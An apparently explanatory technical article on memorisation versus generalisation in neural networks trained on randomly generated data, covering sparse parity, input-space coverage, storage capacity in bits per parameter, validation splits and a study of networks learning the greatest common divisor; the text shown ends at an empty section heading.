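# Memorisation or generalisation in neural networks trained on random synthetic examples

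## What it means to memorise, interpolate or learn a rule

A neural network memorises when it stores only the answers to particular training examples. It generalises when it also answers correctly on inputs it was not trained on. Telling the two apart is an old problem in machine learning, and researchers often study it on synthetic data, which a program generates by drawing examples at random and calculating their answers. After training on enough of these examples, a network can score almost perfectly, but the score alone rarely shows how the network produces its answers.

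A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input, passes it through layers of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and outputs an answer, such as a probability for each of two labels. To set the parameters, the training algorithm takes a small batch of examples with known answers, measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers (the training loss), and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times, usually going over the same examples many times. One full pass through the examples is called an epoch.

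In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, the first layer takes in the whole input at once. A transformer, the design behind current language models, reads a sequence of small units called tokens and uses an operation called attention to pass information between positions. A string of bits can be split into one token per bit, as in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026).

A low training loss only means that the network reproduces the answers it was trained on. To see how it does on other examples, researchers usually set aside a random part of the data as a test set, so that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a network does well on such a test if it is approximately right on the inputs that carry most of the probability, since rare inputs have little effect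 on the score.

### Data from a generator

A generator is a program that draws random inputs and computes their correct answers. *RLVE* (2025), a paper on training language models with automatically checkable problems, gives sorting as an example: one program draws an array of numbers, longer at higher difficulty settings, and another checks the answer. Generating new examples takes very little computation. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a paper describing a library of such programs, adds that the experimenter knows the true process behind the data, which is never the case with scraped text.

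Two further advantages matter more for the question of memorisation. First, the experimenter can count the input space, the set of all inputs (called configurations) that the generator could produce, and so calculate the coverage, the share of that space that appears in the training set. Second, the experimenter can choose a reserved region, a part of the space excluded from the training set, and test the network there. A random validation split is a weaker but more common test that only holds out examples from the same generator.

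The answers are exact only if the program is correct. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited two public collections and confirmed material defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators of SynLogic, a set of logic games. One scorer gave full credit to any non-empty answer, so a perfect score on that task would not show that a model could solve it. One generator could display constraints that contradicted its stored solution.

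The running example from here on is about as simple as a generator can be. It draws a string of 40 bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Three secret positions, fixed once, decide the answer: "odd" if they hold an odd number of ones, "even" if not. The other 37 bits have no effect. If one writes +1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1, the answer is simply the product of the three secret bits,

y = x_a · x_b · x_c,

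with −1 standing for "odd". The generator supplies ten million training examples. The input space holds 2^40 configurations, about 1.1 trillion, so coverage is roughly one in 110,000.

This task is known as sparse parity. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used it in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, with the same 40 bits and three secret positions but only 1,000 training examples. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) studies it in both perceptrons and transformers. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), the task is attractive because a rule that can be written in one line applies to an input space of about a trillion inputs.

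Ten million examples are far more than are needed to identify the rule. There are 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, and each random example eliminates about half of the wrong choices, so a few dozen examples single out the right one. Finding it by gradual adjustment is harder. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) stress that a wrong choice of positions has zero correlation with the answer, even if two of the three are right, so partly correct choices don't help guide the search. They nevertheless found that ordinary training solves small instances, in a number of steps that grows roughly as a power of the string length, with an exponent proportional to the number of secret bits.

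### Four ways to get the right answer

The crudest way for a network to succeed is to act as a lookup table. If it has enough capacity, it stores ten million strings with their answers, but it can only guess the answer for any other string.

Interpolating means answering a new input by blending the answers of similar training examples. (Statisticians also use the word for fitting the training data exactly, as in the notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024).) The simplest case is the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar training example. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, treat nearest-neighbour methods as the typical case of memorisation, because they keep every example and extract no pattern. Yet the nearest-neighbour method can do quite well on new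 inputs. According to the notebook, with unlimited data and a smooth enough target, its error is at most twice that of the best possible method.

Interpolation can work on parity with three secret bits among 40. Flipping one secret bit reverses the answer, but most small changes to a string miss all three. The closest of ten million random training strings usually differs from a new string in four or five positions, and copying its answer would be right about 73 per cent of the time. About 7,700 training strings differ from the new one in exactly ten positions. Each has the right answer with a probability of only 55 per cent, but their majority answer is right practically always. A blend of neighbours could therefore score close to 100 per cent on new random strings without identifying the three secret positions.

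A shortcut is a statistical feature that predicts the answer under one generator without being the rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had used location. The running example has no shortcut as long as every bit is a fair coin flip, because any feature that ignores even one of the secret bits agrees with the answer exactly half the time. Biased bits would create one. If each bit were a one with probability 0.9, a network could score 76 per cent by ignoring its input and always answering "odd".

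The last possibility is that the network learns the rule itself, the function that gives the correct answer for every possible input. In the running example, the rule is the parity of the three secret bits.

| What the network does | Training examples | Random validation split | Reserved region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Perfect | Chance | Chance |
| Interpolation | Perfect or close to it | Anything from chance to perfect, depending on how often similar inputs share an answer | Usually lower, and sometimes below chance |
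| Shortcut | As good as the shortcut | The same as on training examples | Drops if the feature and the answer come apart there, otherwise unchanged |
| Rule | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

The random validation split exposes the lookup table and little else. In the running example, both the ten-position vote and the true rule pass it. The experimenter can separate them by holding out every string that has ones in all three secret positions. Every training string then differs from a held-out string in at least one secret bit. Most training strings at distance ten differ in exactly one, and these have the opposite answer. The vote is therefore wrong almost every time, while the rule still gives the right answer. The choice of region matters, because the vote would still have been right if the experimenter had instead held out the strings with ones in three irrelevant positions.

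### What a perfect training score leaves open

The first column of the table is nearly useless, as experiments showed a decade ago. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled a truck. No pattern connected the pictures to their labels, so a network could fit them only by memorising.

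Zhang and colleagues found that an image network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on random training labels, as it did on the true ones. With the same settings, it scored 85.75 per cent on test pictures after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels, although the researchers had not retuned the training procedure. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones only by a small constant factor. When only some of the labels were random, the networks learned from the remaining signal and also fitted the noise.

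Parity experiments on generated data show the same thing. On a task with 18 bits, nine of them secret, Paren's transformer answered 99.3 per cent of its 2,400 training strings correctly but only 53.7 per cent of new ones. With 16 bits, eight of them secret, and 8,000 training strings, about an eighth of all possible strings, the same design answered every new string correctly. Merrill and colleagues saw both outcomes in a single training run. Their network, a perceptron with one hidden layer, fitted all 1,000 training strings early on, while its accuracy on new strings stayed near chance. Much later, with training accuracy still perfect, accuracy on new strings jumped to 100 per cent, a delayed improvement called grokking.

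Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of functions that a network can represent is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels. The networks in the random-label result can fit arbitrary labels, so this guarantee doesn't cover them, yet they still do well on real pictures. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review the explanations that researchers have since offered. A prominent one is that training favours the simplest function that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that although a theorem links the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good generalisation, they know of no theorem that does so for the simplicity of an individual function. If they are right, nobody can yet argue from theory that a network that fits its examples must have found the rule, so researchers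 have to test whether it has.

Arpit and colleagues found that networks learned patterns before memorising noise, so the result also does not prove that networks merely memorise their training data. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the runs tended to get the same examples right and the same ones wrong, as one would expect if common patterns explained some examples better than others. On random data, the examples differed far less in difficulty. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out real examples peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as it memorised the random labels.

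Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a network from different random starting points on one fixed set of random labels. The copies agreed on nearly every training picture. On new pictures, each copy grew more confident while the copies disagreed more and more with one another, whereas copies trained on true labels mostly agreed. This is evidence against the idea that a memorising network gives a new picture the label of the nearest training picture under some fixed measure of similarity, because all 20 copies would then give the same answers. Disagreement between retrained networks is therefore a useful warning sign of memorisation, but agreement is weaker evidence against it, because 20 networks can all learn the same shortcut.

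The two studies disagree about how the size of the training set affects the number of epochs, or passes through the data, that a network needs to fit it. Arpit and colleagues found that networks need more epochs to fit random data as the training set grows, and took this as a sign of memorisation. Attri and Guth found that networks trained on random labels needed fewer. Their fitted curve gives about 59 epochs for some 3,000 pictures and about 36 for 50,000. They do not know why, and the effect weakened or disappeared under some training settings. The number of epochs a network needs is therefore a poor guide to whether it is memorising its data.

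### Rules and exceptions in one network

A real network can mix these four strategies. Merrill and colleagues found a mixture in a transformer that seemed to be only memorising its training examples for an addition task. Before grokking, it already answered some unseen sums correctly. The share it got right matched the share of test pairs that could be answered by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result among the training examples. The network had learned that order doesn't matter in addition well before it learned to add in general.

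Some tasks require both learning a rule and memorising exceptions. Most English verbs follow a rule in the past tense ("jump", "jumped"), but speakers must remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) model this mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A fixed fraction of the training labels are random and the rest follow a rule, and the network isn't told which are which. They test the network on both recalling the random labels and applying the rule to new inputs. With enough spare capacity, one network can do both. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large parameters, can make the network better at applying the rule but worse at recalling the random labels. In their experiments with image data, this trade-off was much milder in deeper networks, which form their own internal features,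 than in simpler models with fixed features.

The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests that the two coexist because a memorised exception distorts the network's answers only for nearby inputs, while the general pattern prevails elsewhere. Experimenters can use this by planting exceptions. Suppose the generator in the running example gave the wrong answer for one training string in a hundred. A network could store those 100,000 exceptions, compute parity for everything else, and score 100 per cent on its training set and almost 100 per cent on new strings with correct answers.

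## Counting the input space and the network's storage

A network can store planted exceptions, or a whole training set, only if it has room for them. Before training, the experimenter can estimate how much room the network has and how much the data would need, and can calculate how often a random test input will repeat a training input.

### Configurations, coverage and repeats

When a generator makes independent choices, the number of configurations is the product of the number of options for each choice, so 40 bits give 2^40 configurations. Games are harder to count. For Othello, the experimenter has to decide whether a configuration is a board position or the whole sequence of moves that led to it, and can then only estimate how many there are.

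Let |X| be the number of configurations and N the number of training examples. If the generator draws examples independently and every configuration is equally likely, N draws miss a given configuration with probability (1 − 1/|X|)^N, which is very close to e^(−N/|X|). The expected coverage is therefore

1 − e^(−N/|X|),

and this is also the chance that a fresh test input was already in the training set. When N is much smaller than |X|, both are about N/|X|. In the running example that is nine in a million, so a test set of 100,000 new strings would contain, on average, 0.9 strings from the training set.

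Repeats within the training set are more common. Ten million strings form about 50 trillion pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/|X|, so the expected number of repeated pairs is about N²/(2|X|), or 45. Finding 45 repeats is therefore no reason to suspect a fault in the generator, but thousands would mean that it produces some strings more often than others.

Uneven generators can make these formulas badly wrong. Suppose again that each of the 40 bits is a one with probability 0.9. Most draws then come from the comparatively few strings with only a handful of zeros, and two draws coincide about once in 2,800 times. Ten million draws yield only about 2.6 million distinct strings, and about 81 per cent of fresh test strings are already in the training set. A lookup table that guessed on unseen strings would score about 90 per cent on a random validation split, even though the training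 set covers less than one part in 400,000 of the input space.

The safest check is to look up every test input in the training set and remove the matches. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) had to do something similar with web text in *How much do language models memorize?* Their source collection had already been deduplicated, but truncating the texts to 64 tokens made 1 to 2 per cent of the sequences duplicates.

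Test inputs can still share features with training inputs after exact repeats are removed. In the running example, the three secret bits have only eight combinations, and each occurs in more than a million training strings, so every new string has a combination that appeared in training.

### How many bits the answers take up

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, define dataset complexity as the number of bits needed to store the training answers if they followed no pattern:

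K = n log2 V,

where n is the number of examples and V the number of possible answers. Picking out one of V equally likely answers takes log2 V bits. If the training set contains repeats, n should count only the distinct examples, since a repeated string needs no second entry.

In the running example V is 2, so each answer takes one bit, and K, the storage needed by a network that finds no pattern, is ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. A table of answers for the entire input space would take 1.1 trillion bits, or about 137 gigabytes. If the answer is already known to be a parity of three bits, specifying which three takes only about 13.3 bits, because there are 9,880 possibilities.

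Planted exceptions need an intermediate amount of storage. If 100,000 of ten million answers are wrong, a network that has learned the rule must also store which strings are the exceptions. That takes about 808,000 bits, or about eight bits per exception.

K also leaves out the inputs. A network that only has to answer when given a string does not need to reproduce the string. A language model that learns to predict every token of its training examples, including the 40 random bits, would have to store 41 bits per example, or 410 million in all.

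To measure how much of this a trained network has stored, Song and Ye adapt a method from Morris and colleagues. They add up, over all training examples,

log2 V + log2 p,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. They call the sum total memorisation. With two possible answers, a network that is certain and right earns one bit for an example, and one that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 earns nothing. A probability of 0.9 for the correct answer earns 0.85 bits, and 0.1 loses 2.3. The maximum over the whole dataset is K.

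Total memorisation measures memorisation alone only when the answers are random. On parity, a network that computed the rule would also score the full ten million bits. Morris and colleagues try to separate memorisation from generalisation by subtracting whatever could already be predicted by a reference model that captures the true source of the data. They call the remainder unintended memorisation. This works for text but fails on a task with exact answers. A reference model that knows the parity rule predicts every answer with certainty, so even a pure lookup table would score zero unintended memorisation. Researchers who want to measure storage alone therefore use data without any pattern.

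### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of neural networks, which is the largest number of bits of patternless data that a network can be trained to store.

1. They chose a network and generated a dataset of random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.
2. They trained the network for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences in each step.
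3. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down the dataset with the help of the trained network's predictions, and subtracted this from the full number of bits. The difference is what the network had stored.
4. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets. At first the network stored everything, so storage rose in step with the data. It then stopped rising, and they took the highest value as the network's capacity.
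5. They did the same for networks of different sizes and compared capacity with the number of parameters.

Storage grew almost linearly with the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual networks trained with 16-bit numbers stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the networks used little of the extra precision for storage. The linear relationship also predicted storage with an average error of less than 2 per cent when the researchers changed the sequence length or the number of possible tokens.

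The units in one caption could mislead readers who want to reuse these results. It gives a network of 6.86 million parameters a capacity of "23.9 MB", which normally means megabytes. That would be 28 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit number can hold. The figure makes sense in megabits, and the results table in the same paper gives 25.1 million bits for a network of that size.

Morris and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may miss parameters that would store more.

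### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have reported from half a bit to six bits per parameter. Much of the spread comes from how long they trained their networks, how carefully they tuned the training and what they counted.

The highest figures come from the experiment that most resembles the running example. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) trained recurrent networks, which process an input in repeated steps, on random binary strings with random one-bit labels. The networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, and about 5 on average. For comparison, the researchers cite a classical result that a single-layer network can store at least 2 bits per parameter. A tuning program chose the training settings and the number of examples, often over thousands of complete training runs for one network. Few experimenters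 train their networks that carefully, so 5 bits per parameter is better read as what such networks can reach than as what an ordinary run will use.

The amount a network stores also depends on how often it sees each item. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birth dates, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Adding seven parts of useless text to one part of biographies cut the stored knowledge by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times. These figures count only the facts, although the models also had to learn to recognise them in differently worded sentences.

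The same effect appears in the experiments of Morris and colleagues. Their training schedule was fixed, so a network trained on each sequence fewer times as the dataset grew. With eight million sequences, the network trained on each about 256 times and stored only a little more than half of what it had stored from smaller datasets. The researchers expected longer training to close the gap.

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) report storage of only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and made some sequences far more frequent than others, as words are in natural language. At their settings, even the deeper networks were shown the rarest sequence only about 40 times. They counted a sequence as fully stored once the network predicted 90 per cent of its bits, which may overstate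 what it holds, but ignored anything the network had stored of sequences below that threshold. Practice at memorising also reduced the number of presentations that networks needed. After training on one set of random sequences, networks learned a fresh set faster, and the largest one-layer network learned some new sequences after a single presentation.

Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter on very small transformers, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They deliberately kept two settings that hinder memorising: dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters. They used the same settings in their arithmetic experiments, so 0.785 is a better guide than 3.6 for those experiments. They point out that it isn't a limit on what the design could store under other settings.

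The most direct challenge to the earlier estimates came in October 2026, when Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that insufficient training and tuning had made those estimates too low. They taught one-layer transformers random facts in the form of triples, such as (Paris, capital_of, France), and searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact. They tuned more settings than usual, showed the network all the facts at every step and allowed up to 40,000 steps. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, reaching 19 for 49,920 facts. When they tuned only two settings, as they say earlier researchers had done, the networks had to be much wider.

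This is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter once all the parameters are counted. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token in its embedding table. Basareh and colleagues gave every person, place or thing its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, it held 99 per cent of the parameters. The other 4,617 parameters could not have held the facts, which amount to 700,000 bits, because even at 32 bits each they have room for only about 148,000. With the table included, Basareh and colleagues find 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

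They also tried 9,216 facts with fewer and fewer tokens. As the embedding table shrank, the network's width had to grow from 6 to about 45. The reported widths imply 1.8 to 2.2 bits per parameter throughout. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) is consistent with this, since its proof that a width growing with log N suffices for N random facts relies on embeddings that each hold a blend of several answers. Better training clearly lets a network store more, as Basareh and colleagues say, but it has not produced a transformer that stores exponentially more bits per parameter.

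| Study | What the network stored | Presentations of each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Random one-bit labels | Chosen by extensive tuning | 3 to 6 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 256 or more | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, with perfect recall | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 for 1,560 facts or more |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
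| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, with dropout and weight decay | Up to 5,000 | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bit sequences, with 90 per cent accuracy | About 40 for the rarest, in the deeper networks | 0.5 to 1 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the figures of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. This is a reasonable first guess for a transformer trained for a long time with little regularisation. Training settings can change the result severalfold, so an experimenter whose argument depends on the number should measure it on the same network, using the experiment's settings.

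### Parity with strings of different lengths

A network that stored the answer to every possible string would need one bit per string. The next table shows how fast the number of parameters needed grows, at 3.6 bits per parameter and at 32, the most that a 32-bit number can hold.

| String length | Configurations | Coverage from ten million draws | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits | Parameters needed at 32 bits |
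|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 99.99% | 0.3 million | 33,000 |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 0.93% | 0.3 billion | 34 million |
| 40 bits | 1.10 trillion | 0.0009% | 300 billion | 34 billion |

Adding ten bits to the input makes a lookup table of every string and its answer about a thousand times larger. With 20 bits, a small network can store the whole table, and ten million random draws would include all but about 76 of the roughly one million possible strings. A perfect score on new draws would therefore not be evidence that the network had learned a rule. With 40 bits, the table is too large for any network of the size researchers normally use on such tasks, and ten million draws would omit almost all of the strings.

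Storing only the ten million training answers is much easier, and takes about 2.8 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. The other estimates range from about 2 million parameters, at 5 bits each, to 20 million, at half a bit each. On any of these estimates, a network with 100 million parameters would have ample room and one with 100,000 would have far too little.

### Modular division

Song and Ye's main task, division modulo 113, has a much smaller input space. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and multiples of 113 count as zero. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 57, because 2 × 57 = 114, which is 1 more than 113. The first number can take 113 values and the second can take 112, since division by zero is excluded, so there are 12,656 possible questions.

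The researchers listed all of these pairs and put a random half, 6,328, in the training set and the rest in the test set, so no test question could have appeared in training. If they had instead drawn 6,328 training pairs independently, they would have covered only about 39 per cent of the input space, with some 1,580 repeated pairs. About 39 per cent of freshly drawn test questions would then have already appeared in training.

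The network chooses its answer from 115 tokens, the 113 numbers and two symbols. Each answer therefore counts as log2 115, or 6.85 bits, and the dataset complexity is about 43,300 bits. Storing that many bits takes about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter, but only about 12,000 at 3.6 bits per parameter.

For this prime and several others, Song and Ye found that the smallest networks that answered nearly all training and test questions correctly had slightly fewer parameters than they estimated full storage would need. They conclude that training had found solutions more compact than the raw list of answers. The test scores support that conclusion better than the parameter count does, because a list of the training answers would not help with the other half of the questions. The count also depends on a low storage figure of 0.785 bits per parameter. If the same networks could store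 3.6 bits per parameter under gentler settings, they could have held the training answers several times over.

### What the count can prove

A network cannot store more bits than its parameters contain. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of bits needed for each. According to Basareh and colleagues, the same paper proves that a transformer can memorise N labels using a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N. The storage limit still applies. Storing ten million random one-bit labels in about 3,200 parameters would take more than 3,000 bits per parameter, and ordinary networks use 16 or 32.

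If a network's parameters contain B bits in total, they have at most 2^B possible settings, and each setting produces one list of answers to the n training questions. If each answer is one bit, there are 2^n possible lists. If the correct answers were random, the chance that any setting reproduced them all would therefore be at most 2^(B − n). A network with 100,000 parameters of 32 bits has B = 3.2 million. For ten million training questions with random answers, the chance that any setting answers them all correctly is at most 2^(−6.8 million), so a network that does so must have used some pattern in the data.

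The proof does not apply to a network with a million 32-bit parameters, because they contain 32 million bits and there are only ten million answers to store. At the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, however, the network would store only 3.6 million of the answers. Full storage is therefore unlikely but not ruled out, because the measured figures are lower bounds and better training might exceed them.

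Even where full storage is impossible, the network may have stored part of the data. If the million-parameter network memorised 3.6 million answers exactly and guessed the others, it would get 68 per cent of its training set right. It could do better by storing all the answers imprecisely. Collins and colleagues calculate the information in n one-bit answers, of which a share p is right, as

n (1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)).

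Setting this equal to 3.6 million bits gives a p of about 0.84. If the capacity estimate is right, pure memorising could therefore explain a training score of 84 per cent but not one of 99 per cent.

Interpolation also remains possible. A network that literally took a vote among similar training strings would have to store the strings as well as their answers, which could take up to 410 million bits for the full training set, but it could work with fewer strings. With one million stored, a new string would have about 770 neighbours that differ from it in ten positions, and their majority answer would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A network that uses a shortcut, such as always answering "odd", has almost nothing to store, so a small network could use one as easily as a large network.

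A network with enough capacity to store the answers has not necessarily memorised them. In Song and Ye's experiments, some networks generalised without a delay even though their estimated capacity was more than enough for the whole training set. Song and Ye attribute this to speed, because networks of that size took longer to memorise an equivalent set of random answers than to learn modular division. By contrast, Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on ordinary text memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. This change coincides with double descent, in which test performance worsens and then recovers as the dataset grows.

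## Random validation splits and second generators

When a network has room to store its training answers, counting bits can't show whether it did. The experimenter must test it on new inputs, usually with a random validation split. A careless split leaves copies of the test questions in the training set, and even a careful one tests only the kinds of input that the generator tends to produce.

### Making a sound random split

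When generating examples takes little compute, the simplest method is to draw new test examples and delete any that also appear in the training set. An experimenter with a fixed dataset can proceed as follows.

1. Decide which inputs pose the same question. A board position and its mirror image usually do, and so do 3 + 5 and 5 + 3.
2. Convert every input to a standard form. For a sum, this could mean putting the smaller number first. For a square board, one can list all eight rotations and reflections and keep whichever comes first in alphabetical order.
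3. Delete repeats among the standard forms.
4. Assign the standard forms at random to the training set or the test set.
5. If the generator makes several examples from one random choice, keep all of them on the same side.

Suppose a dataset holds all eight versions of each board position, and the experimenter skips the second step and trains on a random nine tenths of it. Almost every test position then has a rotated or reflected copy in the training set. A network that could recognise such copies could reuse the answers it had memorised for them, much as Merrill and colleagues' addition network did by swapping the two numbers.

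Near-copies of training examples are harder to judge. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers to integrate formulas. They first simplified the formulas, so that 2 + x + 3 and 3 + 2 + x both became x + 5. With 50 attempts at each formula, the networks solved 96 to 99.7 per cent of held-out formulas, depending on the generator. Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, replaced every number in these datasets with the same placeholder and ignored plus and minus signs. After these changes, 24, 35 and 75 per cent of the test formulas in the three datasets were still absent from the training set.

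This overlap can explain little of the score. If a share u of the test examples has no near-copy in the training set, and the network gets a share e of the whole test wrong, its error rate on those examples is at most e/u. On the dataset where u is 24 per cent, the network got 0.5 per cent wrong, so it must have solved at least about 98 per cent of the formulas without near-copies, assuming that the formulas Lample and Charton scored had the same share of near-copies. On the dataset where u is 35 per cent, the same calculation gives at least 89 per cent. A near-copy also doesn't give the network the whole answer, because it still has to work out the new numbers. In their own experiments on simplifying polynomials, Piotrowski and colleagues found that 5 to 15 per cent of test examples differed from a training example only in the names of the variables. Removing them lowered accuracy by 1 to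 2 per cent.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score on a sound random split rules out a pure lookup table but not interpolation, a shortcut or a partly learned rule, because the score is an average over whatever the generator usually produces. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) distinguish two goals in terms of L(x), the chance of a wrong answer on input x. Statistical learning aims for a low average L(x) over the generator's distribution, while exact learning, a goal they take from a 1988 paper by Angluin, aims for a low maximum over the whole input space.

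A network can pass a large random test and still get many inputs wrong. If it makes no mistakes on 100,000 random test examples, its true error rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. With a trillion possible inputs, that still allows 30 million wrong answers. György and colleagues prove that ordinary training can do well on average and still fail to learn even simple linear rules on strings of bits exactly, unless the experimenter tailors the method and the training distribution to the task or supplies an enormous number of examples.

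### The greatest common divisor

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, gives a clear case of a network that scores well without knowing the rule. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. Charton trained transformers on pairs of random numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. There are a trillion such pairs. Every epoch used 300,000 freshly drawn ones, so even after 300 million training pairs only about 30 in 100,000 test pairs would be exact repeats. (Deliberate repetition changes the results on this task, as the section on distinct examples explains.)

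Charton tested the networks in two ways. The natural test set held 100,000 pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. Among such pairs, the GCD equals k with probability 6/(π²k²), so about 61 per cent have a GCD of 1, 15 per cent have a GCD of 2, and only about 6 in 100,000 have a GCD of 100. A program that always answered 1 would therefore score about 61 per cent.

The stratified test set held about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. Charton made each pair by picking k at random from 1 to 100, drawing two numbers with no common factor above 1, and multiplying both by k. The result on this set is how many of the 100 GCDs the network gets right.

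In base 60, the best network scored 95.0 per cent on the natural test set but got only 28 of the first 100 GCDs right. Its predictions, like those in other bases, followed three rules.

1. All pairs with the same GCD receive the same answer, with about one exception in a thousand.
2. The correct answers are numbers whose only prime factors are those of the base. In base 10 these are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20 and so on.
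3. For any other GCD, the network answers with the largest number on its list of correct answers that divides it. In base 10 it answers 5 when the GCD is 15, and 1 when the GCD is 7.

The pattern arose because the networks had learned to use the last few digits of each number. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. The last few digits don't determine divisibility by 3 or 7, which depends on all the digits.

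This account also predicts the natural scores. The share of random pairs whose GCD has no prime factors other than those of the base is

(6/π²) × the product of p²/(p² − 1) over all primes p that divide the base.

| Base | Prime factors | Predicted score | Measured score | GCDs right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
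| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 60 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 28 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

Charton makes the same comparison, but the paper's formula for bases with several prime factors is wrong. For base 10 it predicts 88.6 per cent, almost four points above the measured score. With the correct product, the three rules account for the scores even better than they appear to in the paper.

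Network size made almost no difference to the score. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3 per cent and one with about 714 million scored 93.4 per cent. In base 31, every size scored about 61 per cent. Extra parameters help a network store examples, but the same pair hardly ever appeared twice, so storing examples would have helped little. Reading final digits takes few parameters, and in base 30 no number of final digits shows whether a number is divisible by 7, so networks of all sizes reached about the same score. The tiny and huge networks had both found a compact rule, but their matching scores alone would not have shown that the rule was incomplete.

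A different training distribution helped far more. Charton drew the numbers so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, which gave the network many easy pairs. In base 10, the count of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48. In base 1000 it reached 71, then 91 when Charton also made large GCDs more common in training. That last change lowered the score on the natural test set from 99.1 to 97.9 per cent, so an experimenter who looked only at that score would have rejected the better training data.

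A stratified score can mislead too. When Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training, one base-1000 network got 95 of them right but recognised a GCD of 1 only 43 per cent of the time. Since most random pairs have a GCD of 1, this network could answer only about 60 per cent of random pairs correctly, no better than a program that always outputs 1. Scores for each answer and for the best constant answer would have revealed both problems.

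### A second generator over the same input space

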